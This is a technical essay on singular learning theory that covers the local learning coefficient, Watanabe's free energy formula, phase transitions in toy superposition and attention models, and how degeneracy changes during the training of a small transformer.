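More complicated losses require algebraic geometry. A theorem by Hironaka guarantees that there are coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ in which the excess loss is a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. Changing to these coordinates scales volume by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The LLC is the smallest of the ratios $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. The loss $a^2b^2$ is already a product of powers, and both coordinates give 1/2, so the LLC is 1/2 and $m=2$.

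If the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate parameters, its learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the sum of the terms' coefficients, as Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. A regular model with $d$ parameters behaves like a sum of $d$ squares, so its $\lambda$ is always $d/2$. Watanabe gives the example of a small neural network with three weights, where the excess loss is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$ and $\lambda$ is 3/4, half the regular value.

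"Simple" in this theory means easy to specify within a given model, which need not match what people find simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=1$, the output changes in proportion to the change in the weight, so $f_1$ has an LLC of 1/2. Near $w=0$, the output hardly changes, so $f_2$ has an LLC of only 1/16. They consider the example contrived and suspect that the LLC may track a more general kind of simplicity in real networks. Nobody has proved this.

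### The free energy formula

After $n$ samples, the posterior density at $w$ is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L_n$ is the average loss on the samples. Integrating this expression over a region gives the region's posterior probability, up to a factor that is the same for all regions. A region's free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

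A rough argument connects it to the LLC. A parameter whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than $1/n$ contributes little, because $e^{-nL_n}$ has already fallen far below its peak. The integral is thus about $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

$$F_n=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+R_n .$$

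The remainder $R_n$ is random but does not grow with $n$. In a regular model, $\lambda\log n$ equals $\tfrac d2\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

Watanabe's proof assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. The parameter set must be bounded and contain a best parameter in its interior, and the log-likelihood must be analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. All the best parameters must give the same distribution. If $f$ is the difference in log-likelihood between a best parameter and a nearby one, the average of $f$ must be at least a fixed multiple of the average of $f^2$. The last two conditions hold automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether they hold for real data. The formula is also asymptotic and gives no minimum for $n$.

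Now take two regions of the same model, $\alpha$ with a higher loss and a lower LLC, and $\beta$ with a lower loss and a higher LLC. Suppose the losses differ by 0.01 and the LLCs by 5. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energies are equal when

$$0.01\,n=5\log n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{\log n}=500,$$

which gives $n\approx4{,}170$. (The equation has another solution just above $n=1$, where the formula is meaningless.) With fewer samples the posterior favours the simpler region $\alpha$, and with more it favours $\beta$. The odds of $\beta$ against $\alpha$ are $e^{0.01n-5\log n}$, so the share of $\beta$ rises from 10 to 90 per cent between about 3,920 and 4,420 samples. The loss and the LLC of each region stay the same throughout. The shift is abrupt because the posterior weights depend exponentially on a difference that changes steadily with $n$.

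Halving the loss difference to 0.005 moves the crossover to about 9,120 samples. If the losses are equal, there is no crossover, and the region with the lower LLC always has the lower free energy, by a margin that grows with the number of samples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this case to networks that can fit their training data almost equally well in two ways. The free energies of the two solutions then differ by roughly $(\lambda_\alpha-\lambda_\beta)\log n$.

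### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating the LLC of a large network exactly is out of reach, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by measuring how much the loss rises when random noise perturbs the weights. Their method relies on a simple relationship. If the volume below an excess loss $e$ grows like $e^\lambda$, the amount of parameter space with an excess near $e$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda-1}$. A sampler that visits parameters with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$ then finds an average excess of $\lambda/(n\beta)$. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and a lower $\beta$ lets the sampler wander further uphill. Rearranging gives the estimator

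$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\bigl(\langle L_n(w)\rangle-L_n(w^*)\bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n},$$

where the angle brackets denote the sampler's average. At this temperature, $n$ times the average loss equals $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$ to leading order, the same as the free energy. Watanabe proved this for sampling over the whole parameter space. With a million samples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 nats corresponds to an LLC of about 72.

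The sampler starts at a checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a gradient from a small batch of data, fresh Gaussian noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint, with strength $\gamma$, that keeps the sampler in the neighbourhood. The estimate uses the average loss over the later steps, after the loss has risen to its typical level. Steps that are too small usually make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large can make it too high or cause the sampler to diverge.

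The effect of $\gamma$ is easiest to see in a direction where the loss is $hx^2/2$. Such a direction adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. If the curvature $h$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, this is close to the correct value of 1/2, but much flatter directions add almost nothing. The estimate is therefore a count of the directions that matter at a particular scale, whereas the LLC itself is a limit. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves the LLC unchanged under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but have not proved it.

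LLC estimates can be tested on deep linear networks because Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficients for these networks. The estimates of Lau and colleagues matched the exact values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a similar result for two-matrix linear networks. For inputs and outputs of dimension 100 and rank $r$, theory predicts an LLC of $100r-0.5r^2$. The fitted values of the coefficients 100 and 0.5 were about 13 and 14 per cent smaller, respectively.

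For polynomials of increasing degree, however, the estimates were well below the theoretical values. A likely explanation is the scale of the estimator. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of $x^{10}$ by 1 changes the output by less than 0.001, so with 500 samples this direction is too flat to add much to the estimate. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

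Most checkpoints are not at a minimum, so the definition of the LLC does not apply to them. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint falls steadily with slope $g$ in one direction. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull back toward the checkpoint, of strength $\gamma$, stops it. This drift lowers the estimate $\hat\lambda$ by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$, which depends on the arbitrary choice of $\gamma$. Directions of negative curvature, as at a saddle, also lower the estimate. Away from a minimum, $\hat\lambda$ measures how the loss responds to a specific kind of perturbation, and a change in $\hat\lambda$ may reflect a change in slope.

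*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a "local Bayesian model" at every checkpoint, with a prior centred on the current weights, and studies the perturbed network itself, whether or not training has reached a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull towards the checkpoint as ad hoc and proposes a different measure of volume that needs far fewer samples. Murfet said on AXRP that researchers have "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

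### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the free energy formula with both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training. Their network has to store more features than it has dimensions. It receives six inputs, squeezes them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b).$$

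ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix $W$ assigns each input a two-dimensional vector, and $b$ contains six adjustable offsets. Each sample has only one non-zero input, with a random value between 0 and 1.

The group proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the pentagon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input. A variant of the pentagon always outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12. In the hexagon, all six inputs have an arrow.

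| Configuration | Loss | LLC | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with average output | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The LLCs of the pentagon and the hexagon are each half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss. At the hexagon, the other 17 directions all change it, so the LLC is 17/2. At the pentagon, the three parameters that set the sixth arrow and its offset can also vary without changing the loss, so the LLC is 14/2. The prior term is half the squared length of the weight vector. It comes from the standard normal prior, which gives small weights higher probability.

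For the shift from pentagon to hexagon, the formula gives

$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n+2.75,$$

and hence a critical sample size of 601. Chen, Lau and colleagues then drew samples from the actual posterior at a range of values of $n$, using ten datasets for each, and sorted them by shape. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 samples. This is good evidence that Bayesian transitions occur at moderate sample sizes and that the formula can locate them. The close numerical agreement depends partly on the prior term, however. Without it, the equation gives about 445, and the treatment of constant terms was an approximation that the group chose to explore, not a derived result.

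The group also trained 30 models with gradient descent on 1,000 samples, starting each near a square of four arrows. About a quarter of the runs jumped between configurations, for instance from a square to a pentagon. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC rose. In another 400 runs, started from random posterior samples, the loss levelled off at the values of known critical points.

A dynamical transition occurs when a single training run moves from near one critical point to near another. Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning that the posterior also shifts between the same two regions at some sample size. A Bayesian transition need not have a dynamical counterpart, because a run may be unable to reach the region where the posterior concentrates. For example, they never observed gradient descent going from the pentagon to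 the hexagon.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. When the constant terms are ignored, a drop in loss can have a Bayesian antecedent only if the LLC rises. Each transition in a series must also reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before, or the critical sample sizes would be in the wrong order. The transitions observed in the toy model fit both predictions. With the constant terms included, six of the eight transitions had a probable antecedent and two were inconclusive.

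This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Bayesian transition itself, because the antecedents come from calculated free energy curves, several of which use estimated LLCs. For example, the crossover from one type of square to the pentagon falls at about 380 samples, but the group warns against relying on the free energy formula below 400. The loss is also not analytic at the squares, so Watanabe's conditions fail there. Gradient descent did not make the transition that sampling confirmed most clearly, and the antecedents of the transitions it did make have only been calculated.

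### Samples and training steps

The number of training samples $n$ stayed at 1,000 throughout the toy-model runs. The posterior for 1,000 samples already favours the hexagon, yet gradient descent passed through squares and pentagons. The sequence of configurations in training therefore cannot come from the posterior changing as the dataset grows.

Taking $n$ to be the number of samples processed so far, counting repetitions, does not work for the toy model either. With batches of 20, a run has processed 380 samples after only 19 steps, but the plateaus were long enough to show up in LLC estimates taken every 30 epochs, or 1,500 steps. This definition of $n$ is more natural for a language model that sees each text only once, but it still leaves out the learning rate. Near a saddle, doubling a small learning rate roughly halves the number of steps before the loss drops, whereas the critical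 sample size of a posterior does not depend on a learning rate.

The two kinds of transition also differ in how they begin. A Bayesian transition happens when the total posterior weight of one region overtakes that of another, however far apart the regions are. A training run has to move from one region to the other, and the time before it does so depends on the slope, curvature and noise along the path, which can't be determined from the free energies of the two regions.

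### Does free energy determine the waiting time?

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy might still predict how long a run waits. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. Lakkapragada's version replaces the barrier with the difference in free energy before and after the transition:

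$$t_{\text{wait}}\propto e^{\beta_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta F}.$$

The constant $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on training settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

In the first test, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53 on 40 per cent of all possible pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. The logarithm of the waiting time fell as $\Delta F$ increased, but with a lot of scatter, and Lakkapragada counted this as weak support. In the second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the logarithm rose with $\Delta F$. It fell when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to detect transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

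Even the support from grokking is doubtful. The paper defines $\Delta F$ as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, which is positive when free energy falls, but then states that it is negative. With a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, the formula also predicts a rising line, not the falling one observed. A deeper problem is that the paper uses a free-energy difference in place of a barrier. The difference in free energy between two states does not determine the height of the barrier between them, so even states with equal free energy can be separated by a high barrier. Lakkapragada did not measure any barriers and lists a method for doing so as future work, so the experiments leave open whether an Arrhenius law with actual barriers would hold.

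### Replies to the objection that gradient descent is not Bayesian

The theory's proponents largely accept the objection. Murfet told AXRP that the step from the posterior to training is not rigorously justified and that its relation to the number of samples is unclear. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to stages in gradient training is only a conjecture. Proponents argue that Bayesian learning and gradient training have enough in common for the theory to be useful.

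Chen, Lau and colleagues argue that the same critical points govern both the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent, because the posterior concentrates around them and gradient descent slows down near them, so the agreement on polygons is not a coincidence. This explains why both processes visit the same configurations, but not why they do so in the same order. The argument also applies poorly to saddles, because the definition of the LLC and the regional free energy formula both assume a minimum.

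Murfet's main example of the order is the deep linear network, which learns its strong modes first and so raises its rank step by step. Murfet regards this as exactly the movement towards greater complexity that singular learning theory describes. But gradient flow and the free energy both favour strong modes, so the order alone cannot show which explanation is right. The two explanations differ in how much a mode's strength affects when it is learned. Under gradient flow, halving the strength roughly doubles the training time in a network with two weight matrices. If the free energy formula applies to the low-rank solutions, halving the strength more than quadruples the number of samples needed, because leaving the mode out then raises the squared error by only a quarter as much.

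Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised another difficulty. Large starting weights can remove the plateaus in a linear network, but the leading terms of the free energy formula do not contain the starting weights. Murfet had not studied the question, but speculated that the starting weights might enter through the constant term, as the prior does in the toy model.

Other researchers reply by trying to describe gradient descent itself in Bayesian terms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a general Bayesian update rule. It also notes that adding the right amount of Gaussian noise to each step turns gradient descent into the sampler used to estimate the LLC.

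Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, treat late training as slow diffusion through a porous medium, in which degenerate regions determine how freely the weights can move. After a long time, the density of the weights within a region settles to

$$p(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/D},$$

where $D$ measures how quickly the weights diffuse there (in units that set a friction constant to 1). The posterior has $n$ in the place of $1/D$, apart from the prior. Training thus behaves as if it had an effective sample size determined by its noise and by the local geometry, not by the number of steps. The derivation assumes large batches, long runs and a nearly constant $D$. Since $D$ depends on the LLC, this last assumption fails during a transition, when the LLC changes. The result therefore supports a Bayesian description of the plateaus more than of the jumps between them.

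In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even among runs whose training loss had reached zero. Gradient descent can therefore favour degenerate solutions, as a Bayesian learner would. But the strength of this bias varied with the optimiser's settings, which are not part of the exact Bayesian posterior.

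Murfet's last reply is that the LLC does not need the link to Bayesian learning. It describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and an estimate can be checked against other signs that a network's internal structure has changed. In language models with about three million parameters, the estimate changes in stages during training. Using the LLC to detect transitions is separate from the theory's claim to predict when they occur.

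## When the amount of data is the control parameter

The free energy formula compares regions of a loss surface that stays the same while the number of samples grows. The negative log posterior is also a surface over the parameters, and its shape does depend on the number of samples. Up to a constant, it is

$$-\log p(w\mid\text{data})=nL_n(w)-\log\varphi(w).$$

The lowest point of the posterior landscape $nL_n(w)-\log\varphi(w)$ is the mode of the posterior, the most probable parameter setting. Dividing by $n$ gives $L_n(w)-\tfrac1n\log\varphi(w)$, which has the same minima, so a Gaussian prior acts like weight decay whose strength falls as $1/n$. If we hold $n$ fixed while gradient flow moves the weights downhill, $n$ is a control parameter, and the landscape can go through a bifurcation as $n$ varies.

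### Two weights and $n$ samples

The two-weight loss from the theory of saddle passages provides a simple illustration, which does not describe any particular network. Suppose each sample is a noisy measurement of $ab$ with noise variance $v$, the measurements average to $c$, and both weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s$. Then

$$-\log p(a,b\mid\text{data})=\frac{n}{2v}(c-ab)^2+\frac{a^2+b^2}{2s}+\text{const}.$$

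Multiplying by $v/n$ turns this into the loss $\tfrac12(c-ab)^2$ with weight decay $m=v/(ns)$. The zero state loses stability in a pitchfork bifurcation at $m=c$, so

$$n^*=\frac{v}{cs},\qquad a=b=\pm\sqrt{c-\frac{v}{ns}}\quad\text{for } n>n^*.$$

With $v=1$, $s=0.01$ and $c=0.5$, the zero state stops being the most probable state at 200 samples. At $n=400$ the modes are at $a=b=\pm0.5$, so the product $ab$ is 0.25, half the target. The product rises to 0.45 at $n=2{,}000$.

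Nakajima and Sugiyama (2011) proved the corresponding result for matrices in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization*. The mode of a factorised matrix keeps a component only if its strength exceeds the noise variance divided by the product of the two factors' prior standard deviations. Averaging $n$ measurements reduces the noise variance to $v/n$, which gives the threshold above.

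The posterior changes gradually around this bifurcation. The zero state lies above the modes by $\tfrac{n}{2v}(c-\tfrac{v}{ns})^2$. At $n=210$ this difference is only 0.06, so the probability density is 6 per cent higher at the modes than at zero. At $n=400$ the difference is 12.5, and the density is about 270,000 times higher at the modes. Dividing both $v$ and $s$ by a large number $\chi$ makes the change sharper, because it multiplies all height differences by $\chi$ and leaves the threshold at 200.

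The threshold concerns the mode, whereas the term $\lambda\log n$ in the free energy formula comes from the volume of good parameters around a solution. With a flat prior, the mode leaves zero as soon as there are any data, because more samples make the landscape steeper without changing its shape, but the volume effect remains. Nakajima and Sugiyama found that, with flat priors, the mode just fits the data, while a method that approximates the whole posterior still removes components too weak to stand out from the noise. They attribute this removal to the fact that many pairs of factors give the same matrix.

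### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

In the two-weight example, the most probable solution moves away from zero continuously, which makes the change second-order. A third weight makes it discontinuous, or first-order. Take the loss $\tfrac12(c-abd)^2$, with the same noise, prior and target as before. For a given positive product, the prior favours equal weights, $a=b=d=x$, and the non-zero points with zero gradient satisfy

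$$x(c-x^3)=\frac{v}{ns}.$$

The left side cannot exceed 0.1875, so the equation has no solution below about 533 samples. At about 533 samples, a saddle-node bifurcation creates a minimum with a product of 0.125, but the zero state is still deeper. The two minima become equally deep at about 635 samples, where the most probable product jumps from 0 to 0.25. The zero state remains a local minimum however large $n$ becomes.

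A Bayesian transition therefore coincides with a bifurcation in the two-weight example, but not in the three-weight one. In the latter, two existing minima exchange ranks at 635 samples, and no minimum appears, vanishes or changes stability. The shift from pentagon to hexagon that Chen, Lau and colleagues studied is similar because both polygons are critical points of the average loss at every sample size. In that shift, however, the volume term contributes to the exchange.

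Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that, with weight decay as the control parameter, linear regression has no phase transition, a linear network with one hidden layer has a second-order transition, and deeper linear networks have first-order transitions. They interpret the loss with weight decay as a negative log posterior, so weakening the decay has the same effect on the loss landscape as adding samples.

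A rapid change can also be a crossover, in which the deepest minimum moves quickly but smoothly. The three types differ in which solutions can coexist and in whether the outcome depends on the direction the control parameter changes (hysteresis).

| Type | What happens to the deepest minimum | Coexisting solutions | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order transition | it loses stability, and new minima move away from it continuously | mirror images of the new solution | no |
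| First-order transition | another, separate minimum becomes deeper | the old and new solutions, on both sides of the transition | yes, if the weights cannot cross the barrier between them |
| Crossover | it moves quickly but smoothly | possible, but no other minimum becomes the deepest | no, if training follows the deepest minimum |

The three-weight example shows hysteresis if we change the number of samples $n$ slowly and continue training from the previous solution each time. Without noise, weights at zero stay there however many samples we add. Weights in the non-zero minimum stay near it as we remove samples, until it vanishes at $n = 533$. In the two-weight example, increasing and decreasing $n$ lead to the same solutions, except that the weights move slowly near $n = 200$ and may settle in either of two mirror-image minima.

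Two states can coexist over a considerable range of training-set sizes. In a network with a single unit, *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* finds that a second state, which generalises better, appears at a scaled training-set size of 12 but becomes globally stable only at about 15. With strong enough weight decay, the transition disappears.

Coexistence also affects the shape of the loss curve. When Ziyin and Ueda trained linear networks from the origin with added noise, the loss of a network with one hidden layer plateaued and then fell steadily. In deeper networks, the loss rose slowly and then fell steeply, as expected if the weights had to cross a barrier.

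### A posterior over attention patterns

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the first half of an induction circuit, the head that copies information from the preceding token. The model has one layer with one attention head. It receives $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size $V$ and must output the preceding token at every position. The sequence wraps around, so the first position must output the last token. A head that averages over the whole sequence can learn how often each token occurs, but only a head that attends to the preceding position can solve the task.

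Lavie and colleagues assume Gaussian priors on the weights and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the outputs. They then integrate over all the weights that produce a given matrix $G$ of attention values. The resulting posterior is proportional to $e^{-S(G)}$, with

$$S(G)=\tfrac12\,y^{\mathsf T}(K_G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y+\tfrac12\log\det(K_G+\sigma^2 I)+\tfrac12\,g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}g+\text{const}.$$

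Here $y$ contains the correct outputs for all $P$ training sequences. The matrix $K_G$ describes how the head's outputs at different positions would be correlated if attention followed $G$ and the output weights came from the prior. The vector $g$ lists the entries of $G$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance under the prior. The first term is small when the attention pattern makes the correct outputs likely, and the third is small when small query and key weights can produce the pattern. Physicists call a function like $S$ an action. The shape of $S$ depends on $P$, so $P$ is the control parameter.

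The symmetry of the task suggests looking for solutions that combine two patterns:

$$G_{ij}=\frac{m_{\text{uni}}}{L}+\frac{m_{\text{copy}}}{\sqrt L}\,[\,j=i-1\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the preceding position and 0 elsewhere. The order parameters $m_{\text{uni}}$ and $m_{\text{copy}}$ measure the strength of uniform attention and of copying. On such patterns, the action becomes a function of two numbers multiplied by $\chi L$, where $\chi$ is again the factor that scales down the noise and the prior variances. When $\chi L$ is large, the posterior concentrates on the deepest minimum and the transitions become sharp.

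In this limit the log determinant becomes negligible, leaving a balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. The theory therefore does not depend on the local learning coefficient. Watanabe's free energy formula keeps the prior fixed as the number of samples goes to infinity, so the prior's contribution stays constant while the volume term grows. Lavie and colleagues instead scale the prior and the noise together, which keeps the prior as important as the data at a finite $P$, so confirming their predictions would not confirm Watanabe's formula.

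### Linear attention: a transition and a crossover

For linear attention, reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the action unchanged, because the output weights can reverse sign too. With few training sequences, the action has one minimum, where both order parameters are zero and the head contributes nothing. In the setting Lavie and colleagues test ($L=25$, $V=5$), the theory predicts that this minimum loses stability at about 23 sequences. Uniform attention then grows continuously from zero, as in the pitchfork of the two-weight example. For long sequences, the critical number of training sequences scales as $V^2$.

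At about 322 sequences, the curvature at the origin also changes sign in the copying direction. This might suggest a second pitchfork, but the head is no longer at the origin. Lavie and colleagues explain what happens with a simpler action for two quantities $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$:

$$S=\tfrac12\left(r_1\phi_1^2+r_2\phi_2^2\right)+\tfrac14\left(u_1\phi_1^4+u_2\phi_2^4\right)-J\phi_1\phi_2 .$$

If $J$ were zero, each quantity could go through its own transition. With $J$ above zero, $\phi_2$ moves away from zero as soon as $\phi_1$ does, and while $\phi_2$ is small it is roughly $J\phi_1/r_2$. When $r_2$ later approaches zero, $\phi_2$ grows rapidly, but it was already non-zero and no symmetry remains to be broken. In linear attention, $\phi_1$ corresponds to uniform attention and $\phi_2$ to copying. The head goes through a smooth crossover from averaging to copying, and the number of sequences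 this requires scales as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$.

The landscape also develops a second, shallower minimum during this change. This minimum never becomes the deepest, so the crossover is not a first-order transition, but a training run can still end up there.

### Softmax attention: a jump

Softmax makes the attention weights in each row sum to one, so $m_{\text{uni}}=1-m_{\text{copy}}/\sqrt L$ and only one order parameter is free. With zero query and key weights, all positions have equal scores and attention is uniform. The head therefore averages over the sequence from the start, and softmax attention lacks the first transition seen in linear attention. It also lacks the sign symmetry, because attending more to the preceding token is not equivalent to attending less to it.

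To reach a copying strength $m$, the score of the preceding token must exceed the others by

$$\Delta(m)=\log\frac{1+(L-1)m/\sqrt L}{1-m/\sqrt L},$$

and the prior term grows in proportion to $\Delta^2$. For $L=25$, $\Delta^2$ is close to $25m^2$ when $m$ is small. At $m=1$ it is only 3.9, because the logarithm flattens the curve. Weak copying can thus cost more than it gains in accuracy even when stronger copying is worthwhile. The action then has two minima, one near uniform attention and one with substantial copying, and a barrier separates them.

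More training sequences increase the weight of the data term and deepen the copying minimum. In the tested setting, it becomes the deepest minimum at about 300 sequences, and the most probable copying strength jumps. For long sequences, this threshold scales as $L\log^2L$ and is lower than the threshold for copying in linear attention.

The jump at first produces only partial copying. The analytic estimate of the threshold uses $m=1$ for the new solution, which at $L=25$ gives the preceding token 23 per cent of the attention, compared with 4 per cent under uniform attention. In the trained models, the copying pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and was sharp at 800.

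In older models without attention, the nonlinearity also affects whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous, a distinction that the term "phase transition" does not convey. In these models, a student network learns from examples produced by a teacher network of the same design. At a critical training-set size, the student's hidden units begin to specialise in different parts of the task. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found that this transition is continuous for ReLU units but discontinuous for larger networks of sigmoidal units, where poor solutions coexist with specialised ones even for very large training sets. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, also derive a continuous transition for ReLU, using a different statistical-physics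 calculation.

### Sampling and training with Adam

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory at 14 training-set sizes between 1 and 800 sequences, with ten models at each size and token vectors of length 10,000. They trained each model with Adam, then continued with Langevin sampling, a noisy form of gradient descent also used to estimate the LLC.

Both methods gave order parameters close to the predictions. In linear attention, uniform attention appeared first, and copying gradually replaced it beyond about 400 sequences. In softmax attention, copying began abruptly near 300 sequences, where the loss also dropped. The predicted boundaries followed the observed changes in loss when the sequence length and vocabulary size were varied.

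The two order parameters described almost all of the attention pattern in the models trained with Adam. Between 300 and 600 sequences, Langevin sampling of linear attention also produced other patterns, but the two order parameters still captured more than 80 per cent. For linear attention, it is unclear why Lavie and colleagues also report the transition in their experiments at about 100 sequences, when the calculated onset of uniform attention is at 23 and the measured pattern becomes nonzero at about 20.

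The agreement between sampling and Adam is weaker evidence than it seems, because every sampling run started from a solution that Adam had found. In principle, the starting point stops mattering if the run is long enough, but crossing from one minimum to another can take far longer than an experiment lasts. The agreement therefore shows that Adam's solutions are stable under the sampling noise, but provides less evidence about which of two separated minima holds more of the posterior.

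For linear attention, the Adam runs fell into two clusters with different losses, and the researchers kept only the lower-loss cluster. They selected by loss without looking at the order parameters, so the selection did not presuppose the predicted attention pattern. But because of this selection, the results describe the best solutions Adam found rather than typical ones.

No such selection was necessary for softmax attention, because all runs reached the deepest minimum. This is surprising for a first-order transition, since just above 300 sequences the uniform solution should still be a local minimum that could trap a run. A likely reason is that the optimiser changes individual weights rather than following the gradient of the action, which describes attention patterns after averaging over weights. A barrier in the action therefore need not stop the optimiser.

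These experiments therefore confirm the abrupt change but do not test for hysteresis. A direct test would start some runs from a copying head with fewer than 300 sequences, start others from uniform attention with slightly more than 300, and check whether each solution persists. The results for models trained on 250, 275, 300 and 400 sequences are also consistent with either a true jump or a very steep continuous rise. The case for a first-order transition depends on both the measured curve and the two minima in the calculated action.

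### From sample size to a training run

As in the toy model of polygons, each run uses a fixed amount of data, so the jump near 300 sequences does not explain a plateau within a single run. Lavie and colleagues note that transformers in earlier experiments went through similar stages during training. They first used how often tokens occur in the context, then which token follows which. The resemblance suggests that the same solutions matter in both cases.

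More data can shift the balance between the loss and weight decay, depending on whether the loss is summed or averaged. In the Langevin runs, the loss is summed over all training sequences, so doubling the data doubles its strength relative to a fixed weight decay. Language-model training usually averages the loss over a batch, so processing more text at a fixed weight decay doesn't change the balance. In that case, weight decay is the more natural control parameter.

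The same change to the model can also affect the theory and training differently. Lavie and colleagues merge the query and key matrices, and show that separate matrices give the same prior over attention patterns if the token vectors have many more dimensions than the sequence has tokens. But when Zhang's group separated the two matrices in linear attention, the training loss fell in several drops instead of one.

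Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which would make the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This claim is too strong. Their own formula predicts the threshold from the sequence length, the vocabulary size, the noise and the prior. The copying minimum also exists before it becomes the deepest, so runs that start near it could reveal it in advance. Before a second-order transition, the minimum becomes flatter and the order parameter fluctuates more. Both signals would appear in a comparison of models trained on different amounts of data, but not necessarily during one model's training.

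The calculation assumes very long token vectors, long sequences and strong output noise, and it averages over possible training sets instead of using a particular one. The model has a single head, uniformly random tokens and a correct answer at every position, and each position can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Lavie and colleagues outline equations for several layers but analyse only one. They propose next studying a two-layer transformer that can attend only to earlier tokens, to find out whether passing the copied information to an induction head changes the type of transition.

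## What the local learning coefficient shows during transformer training

Lavie's group analysed an attention model with one layer and a fixed training set. A two-layer transformer that attends only to earlier tokens can form a complete induction circuit. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on ordinary text and estimated its local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints to find out whether degeneracy changes when new skills appear.

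### Five stages in a small language model

The model has eight attention heads in each layer, no MLPs and 3.36 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, using each text once. They kept the learning rate constant, which avoids the ramp that complicates Olsson's results.

To divide the run into stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looked for plateaus, where the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time is at or near zero. A stage is the stretch between two plateaus. They then used other measurements to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

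| Steps | What the model learned | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow which (bigrams) | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 17,000–50,000 | no major change identified | −0.34 | +1.8 |

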